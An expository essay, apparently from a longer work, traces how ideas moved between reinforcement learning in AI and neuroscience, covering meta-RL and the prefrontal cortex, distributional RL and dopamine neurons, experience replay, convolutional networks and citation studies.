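A rival explanation is the network model by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, in which the cortex learns by prediction and only the basal ganglia learn from reward. In both theories, slow changes in connections prepare a network to learn quickly through its activity, but the theories differ on which signal drives the slow changes. Hattori's experiment cannot distinguish between them, because blocking plasticity in the cortex should slow learning under either theory.

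In the mouse experiment that accompanied this model, stimulating dopamine at the outcome did not change the next choice. This is hard to reconcile with the version of the 2018 theory in the sixth simulation, where dopamine also carries information about recent results to the prefrontal cortex. The finding is compatible with the original version, where this information could come from the taste of the reward.

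Disrupting dopamine early in training would be a better way to compare the two theories, but many experiments begin too late to observe the slow stage. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, for example, mice had about ten days of preliminary training before the recordings started. By then they may already have learned to infer which side was better, so the data could not show how they learned to do this.

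A separate objection is that most of these networks learn by backpropagation through time, which uses information that synapses in the brain do not have. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* partly answers this objection with a network that uses only locally available information and still learns to learn on a bandit task in which the better arm changes. This makes the theory more plausible, but does not show that the brain uses either method.

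### A learned rule can differ from the rule that trained it

This case matters for theories of values because the trained network follows a different procedure from the one that set its weights. On trial 2 in the bandit table, a loss on the right arm makes the player more confident about the left arm, which it didn't try on that trial. A simple model-free learner would lower its estimate for the right arm and leave the left unchanged. The two procedures can also differ greatly in speed. In the simulation of unstable rewards, the training method had a learning rate of 0.00005. At that rate, a simple value learner would need about 14,000 wins in a row to close half the gap between its expectation and the reward, while the trained network adjusted its choices within a few trials.

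A system trained with TD errors does not necessarily make decisions by TD learning. It may plan, infer hidden facts or follow some other procedure that earned reward in training. A theory that predicts an AI system's values from its learning rule has to allow for this.

The simulations do not show that a system can learn a different *aim*. Both procedures served to collect the same reward, and the researchers tested the networks on the kinds of task used to train them. But Wang and Kurth-Nelson observe that the network does not need the reward itself as an input, because any signal that reliably accompanies reward will do, such as the taste of juice. This suggests how the aims could diverge. A network trained this way might learn to choose whatever leads to the taste. If the taste later stopped accompanying reward, the frozen network could keep pursuing the taste. None of the six simulations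 tested this.

### What returned to AI

The network in the prefrontal theory came from AI, and there is little sign that the theory changed AI. DeepMind (2018) describes training the network with standard methods and then comparing it with data from earlier neuroscience experiments.

Later work in AI mostly builds on the 2016 papers. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the work leading from them to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) treats RL² as an early example of in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a task from its recent inputs without changing its weights. The paper studies this ability in transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and mentions the prefrontal work as an application of RL² to the brain.

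Psychology can claim some of the credit for meta-learning, since Hattori and colleagues trace the concept to Harlow's earlier experiments with monkeys. But Wang and colleagues cite Hochreiter's work for the design of their network.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) is the best candidate for a return of ideas from brain science to AI. It adds parts that learn by prediction to an RL²-type agent. Predictive coding is the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. This idea came from brain science, but not from the meta-RL theory. It is closer to the rival model in which prediction trains the cortex.

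## Distributional reinforcement learning and the variety of dopamine neurons

In ordinary TD learning, a cue that always brings 5 drops of water has the same value as one that brings 0 or 10 drops with equal odds, because both bring 5 on average. Distributional reinforcement learning also learns the spread of possible rewards. AI researchers adopted it because it made their programs learn better. In 2020 a group led by DeepMind reported signs of the same method in the dopamine neurons of mice.

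### Predicting a spread of rewards

Methods of this kind existed by 2010, but interest grew after Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* in 2017. They modified the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from screen images. For each possible move, DQN estimates one number, the average total of future reward. The new program instead gave a probability to each of 51 possible totals and applied the TD update to this whole distribution. After a move, it discounted the possible totals for the next situation, added the reward it had just received to each, and adjusted its earlier probabilities towards the resulting distribution.

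The usual test was a set of 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100% matched a human tester. DQN's median score was 79%, and the new program's was 178%. In 2018 Dabney, Mark Rowland, Bellemare and Munos reached 211% with a method that learned quantiles, such as the total that future reward has a 25% chance of falling below. These were large gains at the time for what looked like a small change, though by 2020 another DeepMind program had passed the human benchmark in all 57 games.

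### How unequal weighting produces the spread

A close relative of the quantile method, distributional TD, is the version that researchers have compared with the brain. It has many value predictors instead of one. Each calculates its own prediction error, δ, but multiplies positive and negative errors by different learning rates:

new V = old V + α⁺δ if the error is positive

new V = old V + α⁻δ if the error is negative

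The result depends on the share of the weighting that goes to positive errors, α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal odds, and a predictor with a positive share of 0.25 currently predicts 5. A reward of 10 gives an error of +5, which raises the prediction in proportion to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. A reward of 0 gives an error of −5, which lowers it in proportion to 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The prediction therefore falls on average until the two effects are equal, at 2.5.

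| Positive share | Prediction settles at | Upward pull from a reward of 10 | Downward pull from a reward of 0 | Error if a reward of 5 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 × 7.5 = 1.875 | 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875 | 0.25 × 7.5 = 1.875 | −2.5 |

The last column shows the prediction that neuroscientists could test. A reward of 5 is above the first predictor's estimate and below the third's, so the same drop of water produces a positive error in the first and a negative error in the third. In ordinary TD learning, every predictor would estimate 5, and none would produce an error.

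Researchers call the high predictors optimistic and the low ones pessimistic, although even the most optimistic never predicts more than the largest possible reward. If the reward were always 5, all three would settle at 5. The spread of their predictions therefore reflects how much the reward varies.

The settled values are expectiles, which generalise the mean in the way that quantiles generalise the median. In economics, *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-known theory of people who dislike disappointment amounts to valuing a gamble by an expectile of its possible results.

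The quantile method uses only the sign of each error. If positive errors count three times as much as negative ones, the prediction settles where negative errors are three times as common, which is the upper quartile. In the example above, the pessimistic predictor would end up at 0 and the optimistic one at 10. A dopamine neuron's firing also varies with the size of the error, so the comparison with the brain uses expectiles.

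### Reversal points in mouse dopamine neurons

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made for earlier studies. Mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. In some trials an odour signalled that water was coming, but not how much.

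For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the researchers estimated a reversal point, the amount of water at which the neuron's firing stayed at its background rate. If a neuron's firing encodes a prediction error, its reversal point is the predicted amount from which that error is calculated. Under the standard theory, all the neurons should have the same reversal point, apart from noise.

The neurons' reversal points ranged from between the two smallest reward amounts to between the two largest. To check that this variation was not noise, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson's group estimated each reversal point twice, from separate random halves of the trials, and the two estimates correlated (R = 0.58). When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their background rate and 10 significantly below it. Differences between animals could not explain this, because in the mouse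 with the most recorded neurons, 6 of the 16 fired significantly above their background rate and 5 significantly below it.

A second task used odours that signalled a 10, 50 or 90% chance of water. If all neurons receive the same prediction, each neuron's response to the 50% odour should fall at the same relative point between its responses to the other two. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odour significantly more optimistically than average and 9 significantly more pessimistically. The researchers found a similar mixture in neighbouring neurons that probably supply dopamine neurons with their reward predictions.

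Day-to-day changes in how much reward a mouse expected don't seem to explain the differences between neurons, even though most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions. A mouse's licking before the reward, a sign of how much it expects, was unrelated to how optimistic the recorded neuron was. Four neurons recorded simultaneously in one mouse also differed from each other.

Distributional TD also makes a specific prediction about why the neurons vary, which is that the more optimistic ones give relatively more weight to positive errors. To test this, the researchers measured how steeply each neuron's firing rose for rewards above its reversal point and fell for rewards below it. Neurons with relatively steep responses to positive errors did have higher reversal points, even within the best-sampled mouse alone. The slopes and reversal points were estimated from different halves of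 the trials, so shared noise could not have produced the link.

Finally, the group tried to infer the distribution of rewards from the neurons. They treated each neuron's reversal point as an expectile, used its asymmetry to determine which expectile it was, and searched for the distribution that best fitted all of them. The reconstructed distribution had several peaks, roughly where the real one did. Simulated neurons following ordinary TD learning did not produce this match, and altering the measured asymmetries spoiled the match. The search considered only amounts within the range the mice had received, which made the task easier. Removing this limit gave similar but more variable results.

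### Other explanations of the same recordings

In 2016, Neir Eshel and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data, reporting that dopamine neurons have a common response to reward. Dabney and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different time windows. Eshel's analysis covered the first 600 milliseconds after the reward, and one shared response curve explained 80% of the variation. Dabney's group left out the first 200 milliseconds, and the shared curve then explained only 40%.

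They had a good reason to do this. The neurons first fire a burst whatever the amount of water, apparently in response to the click of the feeder, and this burst hides any dip that follows. But the choice means that the evidence for variety comes mostly from a later and weaker part of the response.

The group also simulated simpler explanations. Adding random noise to the standard theory does not produce reversal points that stay the same across halves of the data. Some models with a fixed bias or a limit on firing do produce them, as an artefact, but none reproduces the positive link between reversal point and asymmetry. That link could also be an artefact of fitting straight lines to responses that level off, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a curve that levels off more than the real responses do. The link was still significant (r = 0.41).

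A more serious rival is efficient coding, the idea that neurons divide up their work to convey as much information as possible with a limited amount of firing. Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, calculated how a population of neurons should respond to rewards under this principle. The neurons' sensitive ranges should cover the range of likely rewards, as the reversal points do in mice. On this account, the variety helps the brain accurately report the reward that has just arrived, and it need not exist to teach other neurons a distribution.

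Efficient coding also fits the results of a human experiment by Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), reported in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*. Participants predicted rewards whose size varied a little or a lot. Midbrain responses rose more steeply with the size of the prediction error when the rewards varied less, as expected if neurons adjust their limited range of firing to the rewards on offer.

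Recordings alone may not show which theory is right, because Schütt and colleagues found that the rule that moves neurons to their best positions closely resembles distributional TD. The theories disagree more about the purpose of the neurons' variety than about its pattern.

Different inputs might also make dopamine neurons respond differently. In the model that Daw, Witten and colleagues built for the maze recordings, each neuron receives only some features of the situation. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that neurons give different weights to different types of reward, such as food and water, so that an animal can adjust its preferences when it is hungry or thirsty. Both proposals may be right about other experiments, but neither obviously explains why, in a task with only one type of reward, the neurons with steeper responses to positive errors should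 also have higher reversal points.

### Tests in the striatum and the prefrontal cortex

If dopamine neurons train other neurons to predict a distribution of rewards, those neurons should represent that distribution. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues looked for such a representation in the striatum in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024; published in Nature in 2025). Mice learned that some odours always brought 4 microlitres of water and others brought 2 or 6 with equal odds. Both kinds of odour average 4 microlitres, but a distributional learner should represent them differently. Predictors with positive shares of 0.25 and 0.75 both settle at 4 for the fixed reward, but at 3 and 5 respectively for the variable one.

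Two different odours signalled each reward distribution. Across nearly 14,000 neurons in 12 mice, patterns of activity were more alike for two odours with the same distribution than for two with different distributions. A program trained to tell fixed from variable rewards with one pair of odours also did better than chance with the other pair. This evidence appears only in the combined activity of many neurons. When Lowet and colleagues looked for individual neurons that tracked variance, they found fewer than they would expect from neurons that only told odours apart.

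The mice licked equally for both kinds of odour, and their faces, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two. The neural difference is therefore unlikely to have reflected a preference or a movement, but the mice also gave no sign of using the information.

In five mice, the researchers had destroyed much of the dopamine supply to part of the striatum on one side of the brain before training. On that side, the difference between fixed and variable rewards was weaker, but the difference between reward and no reward was as clear as on the other side. This links dopamine to learning the spread of rewards, but it is odd that the mice's learning about the average reward persisted. Lowet's group suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that the information may have come from the other side of the brain, or, more radically, that the striatum can learn averages without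 dopamine.

They attribute the code to the two main types of striatal neuron, D1 and D2. In their model, D1 neurons learn more from positive errors and come to represent the upper end of the distribution, while D2 neurons learn more from negative errors and represent the lower end. Imaging of each type supported the model, as did an experiment in which the researchers switched D1 or D2 neurons on or off before the reward and licking for different odours changed as predicted. A version of the model based on quantiles did about equally well, so the results favour a distributional code but don't identify the exact learning rule.

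There are other theories of why the striatum has these two types. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, propose that one pathway emphasises an action's past successes and the other its failures, and that dopamine amplifies whichever is more useful in the current environment. This would help an animal choose well without representing a full distribution of rewards.

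Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the dopamine system in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, analysing recordings from monkeys choosing between pictures with different chances of reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, 41 of 213 neurons carried something like a prediction error. The reversal points of these neurons agreed across halves of the trials (R = 0.44) and across two sets of pictures. As in the mice, they also correlated with the neurons' asymmetry (R = 0.41).

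The reversal point in this study was the chance of reward at which a neuron's firing crossed its average rate, not its background rate. The reversal point therefore measures how curved the neuron's response is, and a curved response might have other causes.

A second task was a better test because the pictures' values kept changing, so the monkeys had to keep learning. Distributional TD predicts that optimistic neurons will raise their predictions quickly after positive errors and lower them slowly after negative ones. Muller and colleagues estimated a separate learning rate for each kind of error and found consistent differences between neurons. Neurons that responded relatively strongly to positive errors also tended to learn relatively fast from them, though the correlation was modest (R = 0.37). Two other prefrontal areas showed no consistent differences between neurons, but they contained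 few neurons that signalled prediction errors, so that result is inconclusive.

A direct test would be to activate only the optimistic dopamine neurons during learning and see whether the animal then overestimates its chances of a large reward. Dabney's group proposed an experiment of this kind in 2020. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, suggest that the reverse might happen in depression. Chronic stress in rodents silences some dopamine neurons. If it mainly silences optimistic ones, the brain would learn pessimistic predictions from those that remain, which could explain why depressed people often learn less from good outcomes than from bad ones. Botvinick and colleagues describe the selective loss of optimistic neurons as the most speculative part of the theory.

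### Neurons with different time scales

Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how heavily they discount delayed rewards. This variety would be useful, because a single discount factor can give a small, early reward the same value as a larger, later one. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds are both worth 0.5. With a γ of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.62, so a brain that used both discount factors could tell them apart.

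Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, report such a range of discount factors in mouse dopamine neurons. The neurons' discount factors in one task correlated with those in another, which Masset and colleagues take as a sign that the discount factor is a lasting property of the cell. Their model also accounts for differences between neurons in the dopamine ramps that had been hard to explain with the standard theory. According to AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, Alexandre Pouget in Geneva developed the algorithm as pure mathematics, and the Harvard group then applied it to their recordings.

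Some of this variety is between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine in the lower striatum of rats reflects rewards over longer periods than dopamine in the upper outer striatum. Different regions may therefore need different time scales for their tasks, whether or not the brain combines them into one representation of the future.

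In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) propose that dopamine neurons support learning about the amounts and delays of future rewards jointly. The brain could then represent, for instance, a likely small reward soon and a possible large one later. Margarida Sousa told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that the project began after she saw a talk by Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, a senior author of the 2020 study. The summary of her thesis, Sousa (2024), describes the code as efficient and adapting to the rewards in the environment, so efficient coding and distributional learning may turn out to be parts of one explanation.

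### Why predicting a distribution helps a network

The gains on Atari games are puzzling because the programs learned to predict a full distribution but used only its average to choose their moves. Dabney and colleagues think the gains come from the features the network learns to detect when it is trained to predict the distribution.

To test this, they showed a network photographs of dogs and birds. A bird always led to a reward of 1, and a dog led to −1 or 3 with equal odds, so both averaged 1. A network can predict these averages without telling dogs from birds, but it must tell them apart to predict the distributions, and the distributional network learned to do so. When the researchers changed the rule so that dogs always brought 3, the distributional network adjusted much faster than the one that predicted only averages. Its advantage shrank greatly when they replaced the animals with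 aeroplanes and ships at the same time as the rule change, as expected if the advantage came from having learned about dogs and birds.

They found something similar in the game Ms. Pac-Man. The last internal layer of the distributional network contained more of the information needed to redraw the screen than the same layer in the other network, even though the two layers were the same size.

Another explanation is that some distributional methods happen to train networks better. The 2017 program learned by classification, dividing probability among 51 categories, whereas DQN learned by regression, adjusting one number towards a target. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Jesse Farebrother and colleagues turned each ordinary target into a small spread of probability over neighbouring categories and trained networks to predict that. The spread did not depend on how much the real rewards varied, yet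 the change improved results on Atari games, robot control and chess. Much of the 2017 program's success may therefore have come from using classification rather than from information about the distribution.

This explanation does not easily extend to the quantile method, which scored even higher without using classification. Both explanations may be partly right, for different distributional methods.

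### DeepMind's claim of validation

In the DeepMind article that accompanied the 2020 study, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson write that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning". Whether it does depends on whether the brain uses the method for a reason that also applies to machines. They suggest that the variety among dopamine neurons gives the brain a richer training signal, as it does in artificial networks, but they present this as speculation.

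The brain might have other reasons to learn a distribution. One is to code rewards efficiently, since neurons have a limited firing range, whereas a computer can store a reward of any size as a number. Another is to handle risk. Dabney and colleagues give the example of a rat that will starve without a certain amount of cheese and should therefore gamble on the largest outcome, however unlikely. Unlike the Atari programs, an animal may need to change its attitude to risk when it gets hungry, and it can do so without learning anything new if it has already learned the whole distribution.

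The variety could even be a by-product of ordinary differences between neurons. Distributional TD needs some dopamine neurons to respond more strongly to positive errors and others to negative ones. It also needs each neuron to mainly update the predictors that send signals back to it. In the group's simulations, loops that were only roughly separate were enough, but mixing them completely reduced the method to ordinary TD learning. A brain with partly separate loops might therefore learn distributions whether or not they were useful.

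The best evidence for a shared reason comes from Lowet's experiment in mice. On the side of the brain with little dopamine, striatal activity was less informative about which odour the mouse had smelled, which fits the idea that distributional learning sharpens the representation of what an animal perceives. But most of this loss was in distinguishing odours that predicted fixed rewards from odours that predicted variable ones. Losing the information about variance would cause that directly, even if it had no wider effect on perception.

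It is also unclear which algorithm the dopamine data would support. The neurons resemble the version that learns expectiles, but the leading Atari programs learned category probabilities or quantiles. If those programs succeeded partly because they used classification, the dopamine data do not support that part of the method. The engineers who tried the method in 2017 already knew that it worked on games, so the data could increase confidence only in its usefulness elsewhere.

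The theory is better supported as an explanation of dopamine neurons. It correctly predicted an unexpected link between two properties of the same cells, and other groups have since found related patterns in other brain regions and another species. Even so, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), a review from the laboratory that supplied the recordings, called the neural evidence "initial" and listed the effect on behaviour among the open questions.

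The dog-and-bird task suggests an experiment that would be more directly relevant to validation. Animals could learn two cues with the same average reward, with the spread of rewards either differing between the cues or being the same for both. One cue's average reward would then change. If the animals adjusted faster when the spreads differed, and if reducing the variety among dopamine neurons removed this advantage, the brain would be getting the same benefit from the method as the artificial network did.

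## Which way the ideas moved, and which examples get cited

Distributional reinforcement learning is the last of five exchanges between reward learning in AI and the study of animals and brains.

| Exchange | Where the idea arose | Which way it moved | Whether it predicted new data | What returned to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning and TD learning | Animal psychology, then a control problem in engineering | From the study of behaviour to AI | Not much at first; it mostly explained known results | TD learning itself |
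| TD errors and dopamine | AI | From AI to neuroscience | Yes, including the gradual shift of the burst from reward to cue | No known change to an algorithm |
| Model-based and model-free choice | Psychology had the contrast, AI had the mathematics | From AI to psychology and neuroscience | Partly; the striatal signal was not purely model-free, as the theory had implied | No known change to an algorithm |
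| Meta-reinforcement learning and the prefrontal cortex | AI, with an older root in psychology | From AI to neuroscience | Partly; blocking plasticity slowed mice that were learning a task but not experts | Little sign of any change |
| Distributional learning and dopamine | AI | From AI to neuroscience | Yes, the link between a neuron's reversal point and its asymmetry | More confidence in a method that engineers already used |

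Only the first exchange gave AI a new algorithm, and its source was animal behaviour, not brain recordings.

### The usual account

Published histories tend to describe a more even exchange between neuroscience and reinforcement learning. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Sutton and Barto the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. ACM (2025) called reinforcement learning "partly inspired by neuroscience" and said it had "returned the favor" by explaining findings about dopamine. ACM also traced the work to observations from psychology, which is closer to what happened.

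Hassabis and colleagues use the same history as their example of a "virtuous circle" between neuroscience and AI. Their version is accurate given their definition of neuroscience, which includes psychology and all study of the behaviour that brains produce, and therefore Pavlov's experiments with dogs. A reader who misses the definition could easily conclude that engineers had copied a brain circuit.

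Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), a group of 27 researchers, go further in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They call neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI and write that insights into both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. The claim about neural activity is doubtful because, although Sutton and Barto did follow some neuroscience, the dopamine recordings came after their algorithm. The group was also arguing for funding research that combines the two fields. Even so, they concede that the guidance AI gets from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings.

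The story persists in newer work. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (April 2026) opens by tracing the major leaps in AI to a common origin in neuroscience. One of its examples is the discovery that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, although it acknowledges in the next clause that Sutton and Barto had formalised the same signal independently.

### Gershman's thesis and the convergence test

Gershman accepts that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but concludes that "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction". Part of his argument is historical and includes a comparison of Sutton and Barto's 1981 and 1990 publications. The rest concerns how anyone derives a principle from biological data.

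Neuroscientists need some idea of what computation to look for in recordings of neurons, because the recordings alone don't identify it. That idea has often come from another field. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to analyse communication systems, led to the theory of efficient coding. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, led to models of memory.

One answer is that inspiration has to be loose, since nobody could copy every detail of a brain or would want to. Gershman agrees, but thinks that if any resemblance counts, the word "inspiration" means very little. But if only certain details matter, an engineer needs a theory of computation to pick them out, and the brain was supposed to provide that theory.

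Gershman proposes convergence as a weaker but more plausible guide. If engineers devise an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least towards human-like intelligence. DeepMind's claim of validation is similar, but Gershman adds that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. It helps most when several algorithms do about equally well on engineers' own tests, because resemblance to the brain can then serve as another test.

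Gershman's point about data also weakens convergence as evidence, because neuroscientists who look for AI algorithms in the brain are likely to find some agreement. An experiment that could have contradicted a theory is therefore much stronger evidence than a resemblance. In the blocking experiment with monkeys, for instance, the neurons might have responded to the blocked picture, which would have counted against the theory.

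A match between brains and AI can also be too vague to help an engineer. Neural activity is partly random, and AI researchers have several uses for randomness, such as exploring new options and escaping poor solutions. Learning that brains are noisy doesn't tell an engineer which of these uses matters.

### The selection effect

Writers cite TD learning and dopamine because the evidence supported the match between them. If dopamine neurons had turned out to signal movement, as Parkinson's disease had suggested they might, few people outside the field would have heard of the attempt to link them to TD learning. The famous cases are therefore a biased sample, and a reader who knows only them will overestimate how often attempts to link algorithms to the brain succeed.

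A success rate has to be calculated from all comparable attempts, including the failures. Which attempts are comparable depends on the claim. To judge whether AI algorithms tend to explain the brain, one would count every algorithm that neuroscientists have seriously tested as an explanation. To judge whether knowledge of the brain improves AI, one would count every serious effort to build AI from a finding about brains or behaviour. The dopamine discovery doesn't belong in the second count, even as a success, because the idea moved from AI to neuroscience.

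### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years, are the best-known candidate for an idea that came from the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex of cats responded only to light in one small region of the animal's view. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used their findings to design a layered network of small, local detectors, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits.

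The convolutional network meets most of the standard for inspiration. Its engineers knew Hubel and Wiesel's finding beforehand, and a specific part of the design came from it. But Gershman points out that the design also contradicted the recordings in a way that proved very useful. A convolutional network applies identical copies of a detector across the whole image, whereas Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed in size and layout.

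A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels needs 25 weights and fits into an image of 100 × 100 pixels in 9,216 positions. If all positions share one detector, the network has to learn only those 25 weights, instead of the 230,400 it would need with a separate detector in each position. So the brain provided a good starting point, and some of the later success came from departing from it.

Convolutional networks then became tools for studying vision. Ankit Patel (2023) gives an example in *Neuroscience → AI*, a talk to the US National Academies. In 2021 researchers described units in several image networks that detect a change between coarse and fine detail, and another group later reported similar neurons in the mouse visual cortex. This is the kind of convergence Gershman has in mind.

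### Experience replay

Experience replay is a harder case. DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, stored its past experiences and trained on random samples from them. It beat the best earlier program in 43 of 49 games. DeepMind (2019) describes replay as crucial to combining deep networks with reinforcement learning.

Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory directly inspired this feature. In these theories, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly and replays them during rest and sleep. The cortex can then learn gradually from the replays without overwriting what it has already learned. The main paper they cite for this view is from 1995.

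The technique is older than that paper. In lectures for the University of Alberta course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, Machado traces it to Long-Ji Lin's work of 1991 and 1992. Lin wanted to avoid discarding each experience after a single use. DQN's designers added that successive moments in a game are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient. An engineer could think of either reason without knowing about the hippocampus.

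Lin also noted that replaying a sequence backwards can work better. In the earlier example of a cue, a delay and a reward, only the delay gained value on the first trial, because the animal had passed the cue before the reward arrived. A program that replays that trial backwards first raises the delay's value to 0.5, then uses this new value to raise the cue's value to 0.25, so the cue gains value after one trial instead of two. Neuroscientists reported backward replay in the rat hippocampus in 2006, well after Lin had described its advantage.

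Prioritized experience replay, a later refinement, has a similar history. Hassabis and colleagues compare it to the brain's apparent preference for replaying rewarding events. But as Machado explains, the method selects experiences by the size of their TD error, so a bad surprise counts as much as an equally large good one. He links the idea to a planning method from 1993.

Memory research may still have persuaded DeepMind to revive replay, since several DeepMind researchers had studied the hippocampus. An influence on the company's choice of replay is more plausible than an influence on replay's invention.

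### Attempts that the histories leave out

Some companies tried to build AI based on ideas about the cortex. Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to turn a theory of the neocortex into software, and the company used it for tasks such as spotting unusual patterns in streams of data. Vicarious, founded in 2010, published a vision program in 2017 based partly on the structure of the visual cortex. The program could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs, after training on far fewer examples than competing networks needed. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022 for its work on robots. Both companies produced working systems, but neither displaced ordinary deep learning.

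Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate by brief pulses. Their main attraction is lower energy use. Zador and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 20 watts, and that training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain would take about 5,700 years to use that much energy. IBM and Intel have both built neuromorphic chips, and some have used far less energy than conventional hardware on particular tasks. Carver Mead introduced the approach in the 1980s, but *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report that shares its title with the April paper, still lists a shift to such hardware as an open question. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the aim was to save energy or to change how most AI runs.

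Patel took part in a more expensive attempt, the MICrONS project. The US government paid for detailed maps of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, partly in the hope of improving machine learning. Patel asks why the project did not influence AI more. He contrasts neuroscience ideas, which are cheap to try in a program, with costly experiments. He says that on grant panels he has seen "jaw-dropping claims" about what such experiments would do for AI.

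He argues that this is because engineering intelligence mostly requires more data and computing power, not a deep understanding of intelligence. He quotes Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods of search and learning eventually outperform programs built around how people believe they think. TD learning is one such method, which may be why it outlasted more detailed imitations of the brain.

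The switch to transformers also fits the usual account poorly. Recurrent networks, whose looping connections resemble those in the brain, seemed the natural choice for language until transformers overtook them after 2017. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired the "attention" in transformers. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, disagrees, arguing that the mechanism measures how strongly pairs of words are related, which is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention. If the essay is right, transformers should not count as a success for neuroscience, and the move away from recurrent networks is some evidence against following the brain.

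### Citation studies

Citation counts might give a less selective picture because they include ordinary papers as well as famous ones. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces references in AI research from 1950 onwards and finds that modern papers cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary of the study, Frank and colleagues describe AI's reliance on psychology and cognitive science as diminishing. A blog post about their data, *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), dates the peak in citations of psychology to the mid-1960s, followed by a steady fall until 1990. If that reading is correct, Sutton and Barto were borrowing from psychology while much of their field was losing interest in it.

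The pattern is similar in natural language processing, where less than 3% of citations go to psychology and the range of fields cited reached an all-time low in 2022, according to *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, 2023).

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable picture in *The Incomplete Bridge*. Of 3,962 recent papers on language models, 1,006 (about a quarter) cited at least one work of psychology. Work on neural and cognitive mechanisms was among the most cited. However, two of the ten most cited works present statistical measures of agreement between human raters, and papers that cite these are borrowing a research tool rather than an idea about how minds work.

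None of these studies isolates the influence of neuroscience on AI algorithms or confirms Gershman's claim about AI's influence on neuroscience. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports that citations to AI-related articles spread only to a limited extent across neuroscience, although some ideas, such as methods for training neural networks, spread quickly in certain periods. Perhaps a few AI algorithms had a large effect on particular parts of neuroscience, as TD learning did on the study of dopamine.

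Citations are also an imperfect record of influence. Engineers can take an idea from a conversation without citing anyone, or add a reference to the brain after they finish the design. A commenter on the blog post suggested that aircraft engineers probably cited fewer studies of birds after the Wright brothers. A fall in citations may mean that researchers have already learned what they needed from the other field.

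### Three successes in three attempts, or in thirty

Nobody has counted the attempts to build AI from findings about the brain, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a reader knows of three successes. There may have been only three attempts, or there may have been 30, with the 27 failures forgotten. If writers mention only successes, the reader hears the same three stories in either case.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes doesn't imply certainty.

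three successes in three attempts: (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

three successes in thirty attempts: (3 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 12.5%

The rule assumes that the attempts are similar and that every success rate seemed equally likely before we saw the record. Neither assumption is quite right here. But even if we exclude 20 of the 27 failures as too different from the next attempt, the record is three in ten and the estimate is 33%.

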